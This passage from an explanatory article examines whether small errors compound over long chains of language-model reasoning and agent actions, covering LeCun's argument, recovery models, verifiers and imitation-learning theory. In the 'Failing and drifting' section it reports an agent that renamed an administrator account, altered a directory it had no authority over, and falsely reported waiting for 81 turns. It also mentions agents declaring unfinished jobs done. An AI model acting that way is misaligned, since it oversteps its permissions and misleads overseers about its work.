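# How Small Errors Compound over Long Chains of Actions and Reasoning

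## What is the argument that small errors compound?

Compounding error is the build-up of small mistakes over a long sequence of steps. The term covers two easily confused effects: the falling chance that the sequence contains no mistakes, and the growing distance between where a process is and where it should be. In artificial intelligence, the idea supports a well-known argument about how much work a machine can do unattended. If a system gets each step right 99% of the time and the chances simply multiply, it should almost never finish a task of a thousand steps.

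The argument mostly concerns large language models, which produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Yann LeCun, a deep learning researcher and the argument's best-known advocate, explains the procedure in *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The program draws one at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Researchers call such a model autoregressive because its output becomes part of its next input. The program can't delete a token once it has been added, although the model can write a correction later.

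Many models now write out intermediate reasoning, called chain of thought, before they answer. An agent also takes actions. The model picks an action, such as a search or a command, the software around the model carries it out, and the result is added to the text from which the model picks its next action. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, uses the word "harness" for the software that runs the model's tools, stores its notes and keeps this loop going.

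*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives the everyday example of an agent booking a flight. The agent checks the times, baggage allowance and airline reviews for each flight, applies any discounts, and then chooses based on cost and travel time. With twenty flights to compare, the agent already has sixty checks to make. Each check is easy, but one misread departure time can lead it to book the wrong flight.

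### The arithmetic

Let p be the probability that a step is correct, and e = 1 − p the per-step error rate. If the steps are independent, two steps are both correct with probability p × p, and n steps are all correct with probability p^n. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) applies this to a bill of materials with ten items. If each item is 90% likely to be right, the whole list is right about 35% of the time. The sixty flight checks, at 99% each, all succeed 55% of the time. For a hundred such checks, the probability is 37%, and for a thousand it is about one in 23,000.

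*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) proves that the chance of completing a chain without an error, (1 − e)^n, is never more than exp(−en), because ln(1 − e) never exceeds −e. The product en is the expected number of errors in the chain. Once a chain is long enough to average one error, the chance of having none is at most 37%, whether the chain has a hundred steps with a 1% error rate or a million steps with a one-in-a-million error rate.

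One can also fix the success rate and ask how long a chain it allows. Sinha and colleagues call this the horizon length, H_s: the number of steps at which the chance of complete success falls below a chosen level s. Setting p^H = s and taking logarithms of both sides gives H × ln(p) = ln(s), and so

H_s = ln(s) / ln(p).

For a success rate of one half, ln(s) is −0.693. When e is small, ln(p) is nearly −e, so the 50% horizon is about 0.693/e.

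| Per-step accuracy p | Chance of 100 correct steps | Chance of 1,000 correct steps | 50% horizon (steps) | 80% horizon (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.00003 | practically 0 | about 7 | about 2 |
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.00004 | about 69 | about 22 |
| 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.37 | about 693 | about 223 |
| 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.90 | about 6,931 | about 2,231 |

The horizon depends heavily on how much reliability the user wants. With 99.9% per-step accuracy, the horizon is 693 steps for a 50% chance that the whole chain succeeds, but only ten steps for a 99% chance.

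The error rate also depends on what counts as a step, which may be a token, a line of reasoning or an action. If an action takes a hundred tokens to write, an error rate of 1% per action is equivalent under the formula to about 0.01% per token, so an error rate means little without its unit. Errors can make a run longer too. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty.

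### Hopeless or hopeful?

The table's columns for 100 and 1,000 steps look bad for long tasks. For any e above zero, the system will almost always fail at a long enough task. A commenter whose summary opens the forum post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* wrote that halving the error rate would be an outstanding feat but would only double the length of text that a model can keep coherent.

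Sinha and colleagues take the same proportionality as good news. A tenfold cut in the error rate buys a tenfold longer horizon, and near perfect accuracy the cut can look tiny on a test of single steps. Going from 99.0% to 99.1% adds about eight steps to the 50% horizon. Going from 99.8% to 99.9%, the same tenth of a percentage point, adds almost 350. They also work out what accuracy a model would need for its horizon to keep doubling, starting from one step at 50%. The first doubling takes accuracy from 50% to 71%, the seventh only from 98.9% to 99.5%. Somebody who watched the single-step score would conclude that progress had nearly stopped, while the length of feasible tasks was doubling as before. (The evaluation group METR has observed steady doublings in a related measure, the human working time of the tasks that agents can complete.)

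The two sides agree on the algebra but disagree about how hard it is to halve e, which can't be settled from the formula. Under the formula, the horizon is inversely proportional to the error rate. The horizon therefore grows exponentially over the years only if developers keep cutting the error rate by the same factor in each period, and whether they do has to be measured.

### LeCun's version

LeCun made the pessimistic reading famous in March 2023, at a New York University debate on whether language models need sensory grounding. In his slides, he called autoregressive models doomed. He explained his reasoning in posts preserved on a Japanese notes page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* (roughly, "Autoregressive LLMs are bound to err").

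The possible answers to a question form a tree, in which each branch is a choice of next token. The correct answers form a much smaller tree inside it. The argument assumes that at every token the model has some probability e of leaving the smaller tree, and that it never returns. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which is p^n with each token counted as a step. LeCun granted that training, including training on human feedback, can reduce e, but argued that it cannot remove the problem because the model still generates its answer token by token. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a Harvard lecture the following year, LeCun (2024) added that such models are not controllable and that the fault is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". His proposed redesign is a system that predicts the consequences of possible actions and searches for a sequence that meets its objectives.

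LeCun himself has identified the argument's weak point, which is its assumption that errors are independent. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, also from March 2024, he calls this "a very strong assumption". The Harvard slide omitted the caveat, but he had added it by September 2025. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes the slide with "(assuming independence of errors)" beside the formula and the verdict unchanged.

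Fridman objected in the interview that the training data might pull the model towards the truth, since true statements are presumably well represented in it. LeCun answered that people could write vastly more prompts than any training can cover, so a model will always be given some on which it produces nonsense. That is a fair reason to think e will not reach zero, but it doesn't support the assumptions that errors are independent and permanent, and the exponential decay depends on both.

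Brown University (2026) reports that LeCun still sees the language-model approach as essentially a dead end, but he now seems to rely less on the compounding argument. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he gives three limitations of language models: they try to predict unpredictable detail, they lack a model of the world with which to plan, and they fail on the long tail of questions outside their training. The compounding formula is not among the three. He also remarks that systems which generate many candidate outputs and use a second network to pick the best are "no longer pure LLMs". By that definition, the 2023 argument applies only to bare token generation and doesn't cover much of what people now build.

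### What the formula assumes

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions whether it describes the systems people run. The argument depends on four assumptions.

- Steps fail independently, so that a mistake at one step leaves the odds at the next unchanged. Agents do not behave like this: in software tasks, *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found the next step wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one.
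- The error rate is constant. The thousandth step is no harder than the first, and no step is harder than its neighbours.
- Every step matters, so that the result is correct only if each step is. For text this is doubtful. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) puts the share of tokens that really depend on distant context or outside knowledge at about 9%. If a 1,000-token answer hangs on 90 of its tokens, an error rate of 1% on those gives a 40% chance of success, where the full formula gives 0.004%.
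- No error can be undone. An agent that notices a wrong command and reverses it counts as a failure.

The formula p^n doesn't require the steps to be fully independent. The chance of an error-free chain is the product, over all the steps, of the chance that a step is right given that every earlier step was right. What happens after a mistake doesn't affect this product, because the chain has already failed. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) treats p^n as an upper bound on success, on the grounds that an error makes the following steps harder, but that added difficulty doesn't lower the chance of an error-free chain.

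Errors that follow a first mistake can still distort the estimate of e. If a researcher averages the error rate over whole runs, including the steps after a first mistake, where errors are more frequent, the average will be higher than the rate on a clean chain and p^n will be too low. If the error rate rises with length even before any mistake occurs, p^n can instead be too high. So a mismatch between p^n and the observed success rate does not by itself show which assumption has failed. The mismatch can be large. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a test built from chained software requests, multiplying the success rates of twenty separate segments predicted that one model would complete the chain about 35% of the time. The model completed it 72.7% of the time, though the test's lenient grading of earlier segments may account for part of the gap.

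### Failing and drifting

People conclude from this both that long tasks fail and that systems which run for a long time drift away from what anyone intended. In the podcast, Fridman and LeCun move from one conclusion to the other within seconds. Fridman says that a non-zero chance of mistakes will lead to a kind of drift. LeCun replies that the "drift is exponential", then explains this in terms of the probability that an answer is nonsense.

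If the four assumptions hold, the first conclusion follows but the second does not. p^n is the probability of zero errors. It does not measure how large the errors are, whether they push in the same direction, or what the system aims for after making one. A clerk who mistypes one digit in a thousand-line ledger has failed by this standard but has not drifted.

Wang and colleagues describe a run that shows the difference between an execution failure and goal drift. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server. Logged in to the company chat as an administrator, the agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run achieved nothing, and it altered a user directory that the agent had no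 authority to change. This was an execution failure because the agent failed to carry out a goal that it was still pursuing. In goal drift, the goal that the agent's behaviour serves changes during the run. Chen and colleagues likewise list losing track of an earlier decision, declaring a half-finished job done and "quietly drifting from the goal" as separate ways for an agent to go wrong.

Showing that errors lead to drift takes a further argument, and one appears in the comments under *Contra LeCun*. A model learns from text that people wrote, but as it generates, its own text makes up more and more of its input. If the model differs from human writers by a fixed amount per token, a typical sample of n tokens becomes less probable as human text by a factor that shrinks exponentially with n. The post's author replied that such a factor appears in almost any comparison of two distributions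 over long sequences. The reply adds that the important question is whether each continuation makes sense given the text before it, and an improbable text can make perfect sense. The reply seems right. Even if it were wrong, unfamiliar input would only be a reason to expect worse steps, and worse steps don't amount to a different goal. The formula p^n also doesn't imply the "hot mess" theory, which holds that highly capable AI systems would fail more by acting incoherently than by steadily pursuing a wrong goal.

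The argument that small errors compound depends on how deviations add up. If each step pushes the system a small fixed distance in a random direction, the pushes partly cancel, and the typical distance from the intended course grows with the square root of the number of steps, reaching about 100 step-lengths after 10,000 steps. If every push goes in the same direction, the distance after 10,000 steps is 10,000 step-lengths. Neither growth is exponential, which would require each deviation to enlarge the ones that follow.

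## What if steps are not independent, or errors can be undone?

The formula p^n assumes that every task is equally hard and every mistake is final. Most replies to LeCun reject one of these assumptions, or add a check that stops errors before they do harm. Each change leads to a different formula, and some changes remove the exponential decay.

### Tasks of unequal difficulty

Suppose a test has equal numbers of easy and hard tasks. The per-step error rate is 0.1% on the easy tasks and 2% on the hard ones, and the steps within each task are independent, as LeCun's argument assumes. Putting the average error rate of 1.05% into the simple formula gives a success rate of 35% at 100 steps and 0.5% at 500 steps, but the true rates are 52% and 30%.

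| Steps completed | Success, easy tasks | Success, hard tasks | Success, all tasks | Simple formula | Easy tasks among surviving runs | Chance of failing at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 1.05% |
| 100 | 90% | 13% | 52% | 35% | 87% | 0.34% |
| 200 | 82% | 2% | 42% | 12% | 98% | 0.14% |
| 500 | 61% | 0.004% | 30% | 0.5% | over 99.9% | 0.10% |

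Tasks with a mix of error rates always succeed, on average, at least as often as tasks that all have the average error rate. By Jensen's inequality, the average of (1 − e)^n is at least (1 − average e)^n. Once the hard tasks almost always fail, extra steps can hardly lower their success rate further, and the easy tasks keep the average up. The effect is small where most runs succeed and large where most fail. In this example, the 80% horizon is about 23 steps instead of 21, but the length at which one run in five still succeeds is 916 steps instead of 152.

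The last column of the table is the hazard rate, which is the chance of failing at the next step given no failure so far. It falls by a factor of ten even though no run becomes safer, because runs on hard tasks fail early and the runs that survive are almost all on easy ones. Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, describe the same effect in populations of people, animals and machines, where the individuals at highest risk tend to leave first. For example, released prisoners reoffend less often as the years pass, but this could happen even if nobody's own risk changed, because those most likely to reoffend have already done so.

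Only differences between tasks have this effect. If every task contains the same mixture of easy and hard steps, success is slightly less likely than the simple formula predicts. For example, a task with fifty steps at a 0.1% error rate and fifty at 2% succeeds 34.6% of the time, compared with 34.8% for a task with a hundred steps at the average rate of 1.05%.

Real data on models that try the same problem many times show a similar pattern. On any single problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) reports that for the Pythia family of language models, this chance, averaged over 128 mathematics problems, shrank much more slowly, as a power law. This happened because the models almost never solved some of the problems in a single attempt.

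Unequal difficulty therefore makes it hard to infer a hazard rate from a curve of success against task length. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a shallow enough curve of the type METR fits to its agents could come equally well from tasks that each have a constant hazard rate or from tasks whose hazard rate rises. Running each task twice provides the missing information. With constant rates, the chance that two 100-step runs of the same task both succeed equals the chance that one 200-step run succeeds, which is 42% in the example above. If runs became safer as they went on, the long run would succeed more often than both short runs would. The test assumes that two runs of a task are independent, and that a long task is like a short one continued for longer.

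### Errors that the system can undo

A forum comment reproduced in *Contra LeCun* calls LeCun "trivially wrong" because "inner monologue works". *Beyond Exponential Decay* credits the comment to the pseudonymous writer Gwern. A model that reasons in writing can write a wrong answer and then correct it. When it does, the probability of a wrong final answer rises and then falls, which could not happen if errors were permanent.

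Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, gave a small Llama 3 model the false opening "Mark Zuckerberg is the CEO of Apple" to continue. The model sometimes corrected the company to Facebook and sometimes continued with the falsehood. Sawtell-Rickson adds that the systems LeCun favours, which predict the consequences of their actions, would accumulate prediction errors too.

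These examples establish only that the chance of recovery is above zero. How much it helps depends on its size. Miranda proposes a two-state model as the alternative to LeCun's. At each step, a system that is on track goes off track with probability e, and a system that is off track returns with probability r. If x is the chance of being on track now, the chance one step later is

x(1 − e) + (1 − x)r.

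Setting this equal to x gives the long-run chance of being on track, r/(r + e). For e = 0.01 and r = 0.2 it is about 95%. The chance settles near this value within about ten steps and stays there, however long the chain is. The system makes nine or ten mistakes per thousand steps, but it gets back on track an average of five steps after each one.

In the long run, the share of time the system is on track depends only on the ratio of r to e. Doubling r to 0.4 has the same effect as halving e to 0.005, since both give 97.6%. So a developer who can't make a model more accurate may still be able to improve its results by making it better at noticing its mistakes. But recovery has to be reasonably common. With e at 0.01, the system is on track half the time if r is 0.01, and only 9% of the time if r is 0.001.

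Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, tested essentially the same formula by having models answer a question and then reconsider their latest answer over five rounds. If CL is the chance that a correct answer stays correct and CS is the chance that a wrong answer becomes correct, accuracy should approach CS/(1 − CL + CS). This is r/(r + e) with CS as r and 1 − CL as e. The researchers estimated CL and CS from one round of correction, and the predicted accuracy curves lay close to the measured ones across eight models and eight datasets. When they changed the starting accuracy, the final accuracy stayed the same.

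That last result also means that accuracy can fall. A model that spoils 5% of its correct answers and repairs 20% of its wrong ones each round ends up near 80%, even if it began at 95%. The experiment also dealt with single answers that nothing else depended on. In a long task, later work builds on earlier mistakes, so an error probably becomes harder to undo the longer it goes unnoticed.

In the same forum exchange, a commenter on LeCun's side argued that a model trained on human text has seen few examples of its own kind of mistake being corrected, and that a sufficient collection would have to be many times the size of the internet. The commenter gave the example of a chess game in which a model wrongly writes that the queen is gone, treats this as true, and then plays worse. *Contra LeCun* replied that a model needs to learn only how to correct small deviations, because it can then stop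 mistakes before they grow. The commenter later had GPT-4 play a game. It made good legal moves until well into the game, when it listed three candidate moves that were all illegal. Even so, the commenter reported becoming less convinced that language models were doomed. Developers now routinely train models on the models' own attempts, which supplies many of the examples that the commenter thought nobody would ever collect.

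### Catching errors before they take effect

Suppose a check catches a share c of errors and the system then redoes the step. The per-step error rate falls from e to about e(1 − c). Because the horizon is inversely proportional to the error rate, it grows by a factor of 1/(1 − c). Catching half of all errors doubles the horizon. At 99% per-step accuracy, catching 90% of errors raises the 50% horizon from 69 steps to about 690, and catching 99% raises it to about 6,900. False alarms add time but don't make the result wrong.

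Miranda therefore thinks the useful comparison is between autoregressive models with a verifier and the same models without one. A verifier is a program that accepts or rejects a piece of work, such as the checker for the proof language Lean. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) had already argued in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that compounding errors show a model failing to carry out a plan, but that the model may still have learned a good one. A program could recover that plan by checking each step and backtracking.

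Bachmann and Nagarajan worried more that a model might never learn the plan. They gave models a map of several paths leading out from a central point and asked for the path to a given goal. During training, the model sees the correct path so far and only has to supply the next point. It can find every point after the first by looking up the next link on the map, so it never learns to look ahead, which it must do to choose the first point. Both types of neural network they tested failed at this simple task. In such a case, the error rate is very high at one step and depends little on the length of the chain.

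A system with a verifier can fail by running out of attempts or by accepting a wrong result. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* treats the two separately. Suppose that the check rejects a share ρ of attempts, the system may make up to R attempts at each step, and a share α of accepted results is wrong. The chance of completing N steps with every result correct is then at least

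[(1 − ρ^R)(1 − α)]^N.

In the paper's example, a chain has 100 steps, the check rejects half of all attempts, and the system may try each step up to 12 times. If only 0.02% of accepted results are wrong, the whole chain is correct more than 95.6% of the time and takes fewer than 200 attempts on average. If 1% are wrong, the guaranteed success rate drops to 36%, and more retries can't raise it above 37% because they reduce only ρ^R, the chance that the check rejects every attempt at a step. The guarantee still falls exponentially with the number of steps, but with α, the share of accepted results that are wrong, in place of e. To guarantee 95% success in this way, α must be below about 0.05% for 100 steps and 0.005% for 1,000, so it must shrink in proportion as the chain gets longer.

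### Few steps that matter

Mikhail Arbuzov and four co-authors argue in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that LeCun's formula counts the wrong thing. A minority of "key" tokens depend on distant context or outside knowledge. Examples are a factual claim, a logical connective or a reference back to somebody mentioned earlier. The other tokens follow from grammar and the nearby text, and the authors expect their error rate to approach zero as context builds up. For k key tokens in a text of n tokens, they write

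P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k).

If e_non is close to zero, length affects the outcome only by changing k. In the earlier example, a text of 1,000 tokens depends on 90 of them, each with a 1% error rate. If the text were a hundred times longer, the outcome would depend almost entirely on how much k grew.

| Growth of k | Key tokens in 100,000 | Chance that all are right |
|---|---|---|
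| In proportion to n | 9,000 | practically 0 |
| With the square root of n | 900 | 0.01% |
| With the logarithm of n | 150 | 22% |
| None beyond 90 | 90 | 40% |

The paper supposes that k grows more slowly than n, but its evidence doesn't establish this. Its main evidence is the 9% share, and a fixed share makes k proportional to n. The decay is then about eleven times slower but still exponential. The paper also cites a method that compresses context by 99% with little loss of accuracy, but the remaining 1% still grows in proportion to the original text. It acknowledges that nobody has yet measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

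A token can ruin the answer even if it doesn't depend on distant context. A minus sign may depend only on the line above, but dropping it can still make the final answer wrong.

In a sequel, *The Architecture of Errors*, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) argue that failures within one field of work, such as contract review, fall into a few recurring types that developers can fix one by one. They cite a finding that two error types make up 86% of failures on HumanEval, a programming test. But one of the two, AssertionError, is what Python reports when a program fails a test's check, so it can cover many different mistakes. They also concede that reliability remains difficult to achieve when the number of hard decisions grows with the length of the task. Much of the work people give to agents is probably like this. For example, comparing forty flights takes twice as many checks as comparing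 twenty.

*Why Energy-Based Models?* (Miranda, 2026) offers a simpler hypothesis that is consistent with LeCun's formula. AI companies may have used data, computing power and further training to reduce the error rate per step, e, until the usable length, roughly 1/e, exceeds what users need. The evidence is circumstantial. In 2022 a person had to watch nearly every step, and by 2026 agents routinely ran for many steps.

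### What brings the decay back

The two-state model keeps a system on track 95% of the time only if every error stays repairable. Wang and colleagues add a third state, permanent failure. A system that is off track returns with probability r at each step or fails for good with probability b. The share of errors that become permanent is b/(r + b), so the chain behaves roughly as if its error rate were

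e × b/(r + b).

For e = 0.01, r = 0.2 and b = 0.01, one error in 21 is fatal, and half of all runs have failed permanently after about 1,500 steps. A system that can't recover reaches that point after 69 steps, so recovery extends it more than twentyfold, but the share of surviving runs still decays exponentially. In Wang and colleagues' example, e is 0.03 and b is 0.05. Raising r from zero to 0.25 increases the share of runs that survive 100 steps from about 10% to about 60%, but even with the higher r, only about 1% survive 1,000 steps.

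Real tasks end, which limits the number of steps at which a run can fail. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits chains of this kind to agent runs with two end states, success and fatal failure, and the outcome depends on which comes first. If each step has a 2% chance of ending the run in success and a 0.1% chance of ending it in fatal failure, the run succeeds about 95% of the time.

Some actions, such as sending a message, cannot be undone once taken. Attempts to recover can also do damage. Wang and colleagues cite a benchmark in which retrying an action whose confirmation was lost duplicated the action's external effects in 53% of trials.

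Errors that nobody notices also keep r low. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs, nearly all by teams of agents answering questions. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the mistake was available before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically the agents made a new plan that changed the next action but kept the underlying false belief. Restoring a saved earlier state would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the stopping rule, so the restored agents would have repeated it. The sample excluded runs that recovered and succeeded, so these figures make recovery look rarer than it is. A language model annotated the runs, and the researchers did not have humans check its reliability.

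*CUA-Recovery* (2026) tests recovery more directly. Six agents that operate desktop computers took over tasks in which another agent had already gone wrong, at six different depths into the task. The highest rate of recognising the inherited error was 44.0%, and the highest rate of completing the task within three attempts was 25.5%. The benchmark draws its errors from failed runs, so they are probably harder to repair than ordinary errors.

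Correlated mistakes limit what checking can do. Two independent checks that each catch 90% of errors catch 99% between them. If the second check misses exactly what the first one misses, it adds nothing. This can easily happen when the worker and the checker are the same model or have the same information. If a share s of errors gets past every available check, checking cannot multiply the horizon by more than 1/s. Retries have the same weakness, since a model that lacks a fact is likely to get it wrong every time.

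Correlation between the steps of one run is a different matter. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) covers 23,392 runs by ten models and finds that success often falls faster than the geometric formula predicts. One model, Qwen3 30B, succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, which implies 33.0% on tasks about four times as long, but it managed only 22.2%. The paper's explanation is that agents tend to persist in an error once they have made it. Since nothing that follows a first mistake can lower the chance of an error-free run, the longer tasks must have been harder at each step, or the risk was rising before anything had gone wrong. The averages over all ten models also point the other way. Success on short tasks was 76.3%, and the fourth power of that is 34%, well below the 50.5% measured on long tasks. (Differences between the models would raise the prediction somewhat.)

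*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) gives LeCun's side better support. A geometric curve fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. But the only alternatives tested were a straight line and a sudden drop, and neither allows for recovery from errors or for tasks of unequal difficulty.

In theory, the decay could be faster than exponential. Majumdar (2026) derives this in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* for a model whose errors make further errors more likely. The derivation needs a minimum error rate per token, but the printed proposition assumes a maximum. Majumdar also grants that a paraphrase with the right meaning causes no drift, and that occasional checks by a reliable verifier slow the decline.

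### Telling the models apart

Miranda suggests fitting the geometric formula and the two-state model to curves of success against length and seeing which does better, but has reported no results. Such a comparison could show that the simple formula is wrong without showing why. A curve that falls more slowly than (1 − e)^n might come from recovery. It might equally come from a mix of easy and hard tasks with no recovery at all, like the one that still had 30% success at 500 steps. Choosing between the models takes other facts about the system:

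- how much the error rate varies between tasks, which repeated runs of the same task can reveal;
- how often the system repairs an error and how often the error becomes permanent, counted over successful runs as well as failed ones;
- which errors the checks miss, and whether a second check or a retry misses the same ones;
- how the number of decisions that can sink the task grows with its length.

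The answers can differ for the same model in different jobs. A coding agent with thorough tests can run them after each change and discard whatever fails, so r is high and few errors are permanent. If the same agent sends payments that nobody reviews, each wrong payment is final, and p^n is close to the right formula.

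## Does one error make the next more likely?

An early mistake can spoil the rest of a chain in two ways. Suppose a clerk writes down a wrong subtotal. Even if the clerk adds perfectly from then on, every later subtotal will inherit the error and be wrong by the same amount. The mistake may also make the clerk more likely to make new errors. Correcting the subtotal removes the inherited error, but it may not restore the clerk's accuracy.

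Neither effect changes the chance of an error-free chain. But they determine how much damage a first error does, which matters when partial success counts or the system can recover.

### Copying a teacher

The oldest theory of how errors lead to more errors comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns a task by copying a teacher's recorded decisions. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) trained programs to steer a car in a racing game by copying a human player. Suppose such a program sometimes picks the wrong action, even in situations the teacher met. One wrong turn of the wheel can take the car to the edge of the track, where the teacher never drove. The program has no example of what to do there, so it is likely to steer badly again.

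Ross and Bagnell had already proved that over T steps, each with a cost of at most 1, the program's total cost exceeds the teacher's by at most T²e. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short informal derivation. The first mistake comes at step t with probability e(1 − e)^(t − 1). In the worst case, the program never recovers and incurs a cost of 1 at that step and every later one, for a total of T − t + 1. Multiplying this total by the probability and summing over all values of t gives about T²e/2 when Te is small. The result grows with T² because a longer chain has both more opportunities for a first mistake and more steps that the mistake can ruin.

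The table shows the result for an error rate of 0.1%.

| Steps T | Expected cost if the first mistake ruins every later step | Expected cost if each mistake ruins one step |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 200 | 18.8 | 0.2 |
| 400 | 70.5 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 368 | 1 |

Doubling the length nearly quadruples the cost in the middle column, until the cost approaches its ceiling of T.

Mistakes can grow with the square of T even if the program is equally reliable at every step. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. The expected number of mistakes is the same as if the program copied a yes-or-no value forward at every step and accidentally flipped it with probability e. A flipped value stays wrong until another accident flips it back, so the expected number of wrong items at first grows in proportion to T²e.

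### Training on the learner's own states

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. In its simplest form it works as follows.

1. The teacher performs the task, and the program trains on the recordings.
2. The program performs the task itself, mistakes included.
3. The teacher looks at the situations that the program got into and says what the right action would have been in each.
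4. The program trains again on all the data collected so far.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the developer keeps the version that performs best on fresh runs.

After a few rounds, the data include cars at the edge of the track, together with the steering that brings them back.

The guarantee depends on a number u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total penalty if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. If the program acts for the first t steps of one run and the first t − 1 steps of another, and the teacher finishes both, the runs differ only in who makes the decision at step t. If the program disagrees with the teacher with average probability e in the situations it reaches on its own, letting it make that decision adds on average at most ue. Going from a run entirely by the teacher to one entirely by the program takes T such changes, so the total added penalty is at most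 uTe.

If a good driver can get the car back to the middle of the track within a few steps, u is a small constant and the bound grows in proportion to T. If a single wrong action can ruin everything that follows, u may be as large as T, and the bound is T²e again. DAgger can therefore help with irreversible mistakes only by making them rarer.

The two bounds also use different error rates. In T²e, e is the program's error rate in the situations the teacher encounters, and in uTe it is the error rate in the situations the program itself reaches. A program can do very well in the teacher's situations and badly in its own, and a test on recordings of the teacher would not reveal this.

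### When copying alone is enough

A bound of T²e does not show how small e becomes with more data. Longer recordings contain more decisions to learn from, which might make up for the longer task. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) show in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that under some conditions it does. They study programs trained with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a program more when it gave less probability to the teacher's actual choice. Developers train language models on human text with the same loss.

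Their proof is based on whole runs rather than on the error averaged over single steps. If the teacher always acts the same way in the same situation, and the program uses one rule for all steps, the bound on the program's extra penalty after n recorded runs is proportional to T/n, where the older analysis gave T²/n. If the total penalty for a run has a fixed ceiling, for example because only the final result counts, the bound doesn't depend on T. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the gap between program and teacher didn't grow with the length of the run. In simplified experiments on generating text, the gap was largely independent of length, though the results were less clear-cut.

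The theorem assumes that the program can represent the teacher's behaviour exactly. It also weakens when the teacher acts partly at random, because the cost can then grow with the square of T again unless mistakes are recoverable in roughly the sense that u measures. People write the same thing in many ways, and no model is likely to match them exactly, so the result gives developers of language models some reason for optimism but no guarantee.

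The problem is harder for robots, because a program that chooses a steering angle is always slightly off, whereas one that chooses between left and right can be exactly correct. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that such small deviations can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a stable system, where disturbances normally die away on their own.

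The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own teacher. Each teacher's behaviour keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other, and the program has too little data to tell which system it is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it wouldn't imitate either teacher. If a program responds smoothly and predictably to its situation and imitates its teacher well, then in one of the systems each deviation will enlarge the next.

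The theorem shows only that such cases exist, so a given robot may not face them. Simchowitz and colleagues also found ways to avoid the problem. A program can commit to several actions at once before taking a new observation, vary its actions at random in a way that depends on the situation, or learn from a teacher whose recordings cover a wide enough range of situations. If the system itself is unstable, however, no method that learns only by watching the teacher can avoid exponential growth in error.

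Tokens are discrete, so text is the easier case, where the known bounds on error grow at most as a power of T, the number of steps. LeCun has said that drift is exponential. A similar claim holds for robot control, but imitation theory doesn't support it for text.

### From actions to text

Language models have the same mismatch between training and use. During training on human text, a model predicts each token from the correct tokens before it, but when it writes, it has to continue from its own output. Researchers call this exposure bias. Sinha and colleagues point to a 2015 paper by Ranzato and co-authors that proposed fixing it with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes a whole sequence by itself and receives a reward for the result. As in DAgger, the model trains on situations it produced, but it learns from a reward instead of a teacher's corrections.

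Exposure bias is usually attributed to unfamiliar input, as with the car at the edge of the track. But a language model could also go wrong because errors are familiar. A page with several wrong sums is more likely than most to contain another, and a model trained to continue text convincingly may continue the pattern. The two explanations imply different effects of model size. A larger model has seen more and generalises better, so unfamiliar input should cause it fewer errors, but it is also better at picking up patterns in its context, so it may be more likely to continue a run of mistakes.

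### The running-sum experiment

Sinha and colleagues designed a task to separate these effects from failures of knowledge and planning. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received one or more words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. The dictionary supplied the knowledge and the list of words supplied the plan, so the model only had to execute the plan.

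The first experiment used one word per turn and required an answer without any written reasoning. It tested four Qwen3 models, from 4 to 32 billion parameters, and three Gemma3 models, from 4 to 27 billion. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant error rate, that would mean an accuracy of at most 95.5% per turn. Since the model was almost perfect on the first turn, its error rate must have risen.

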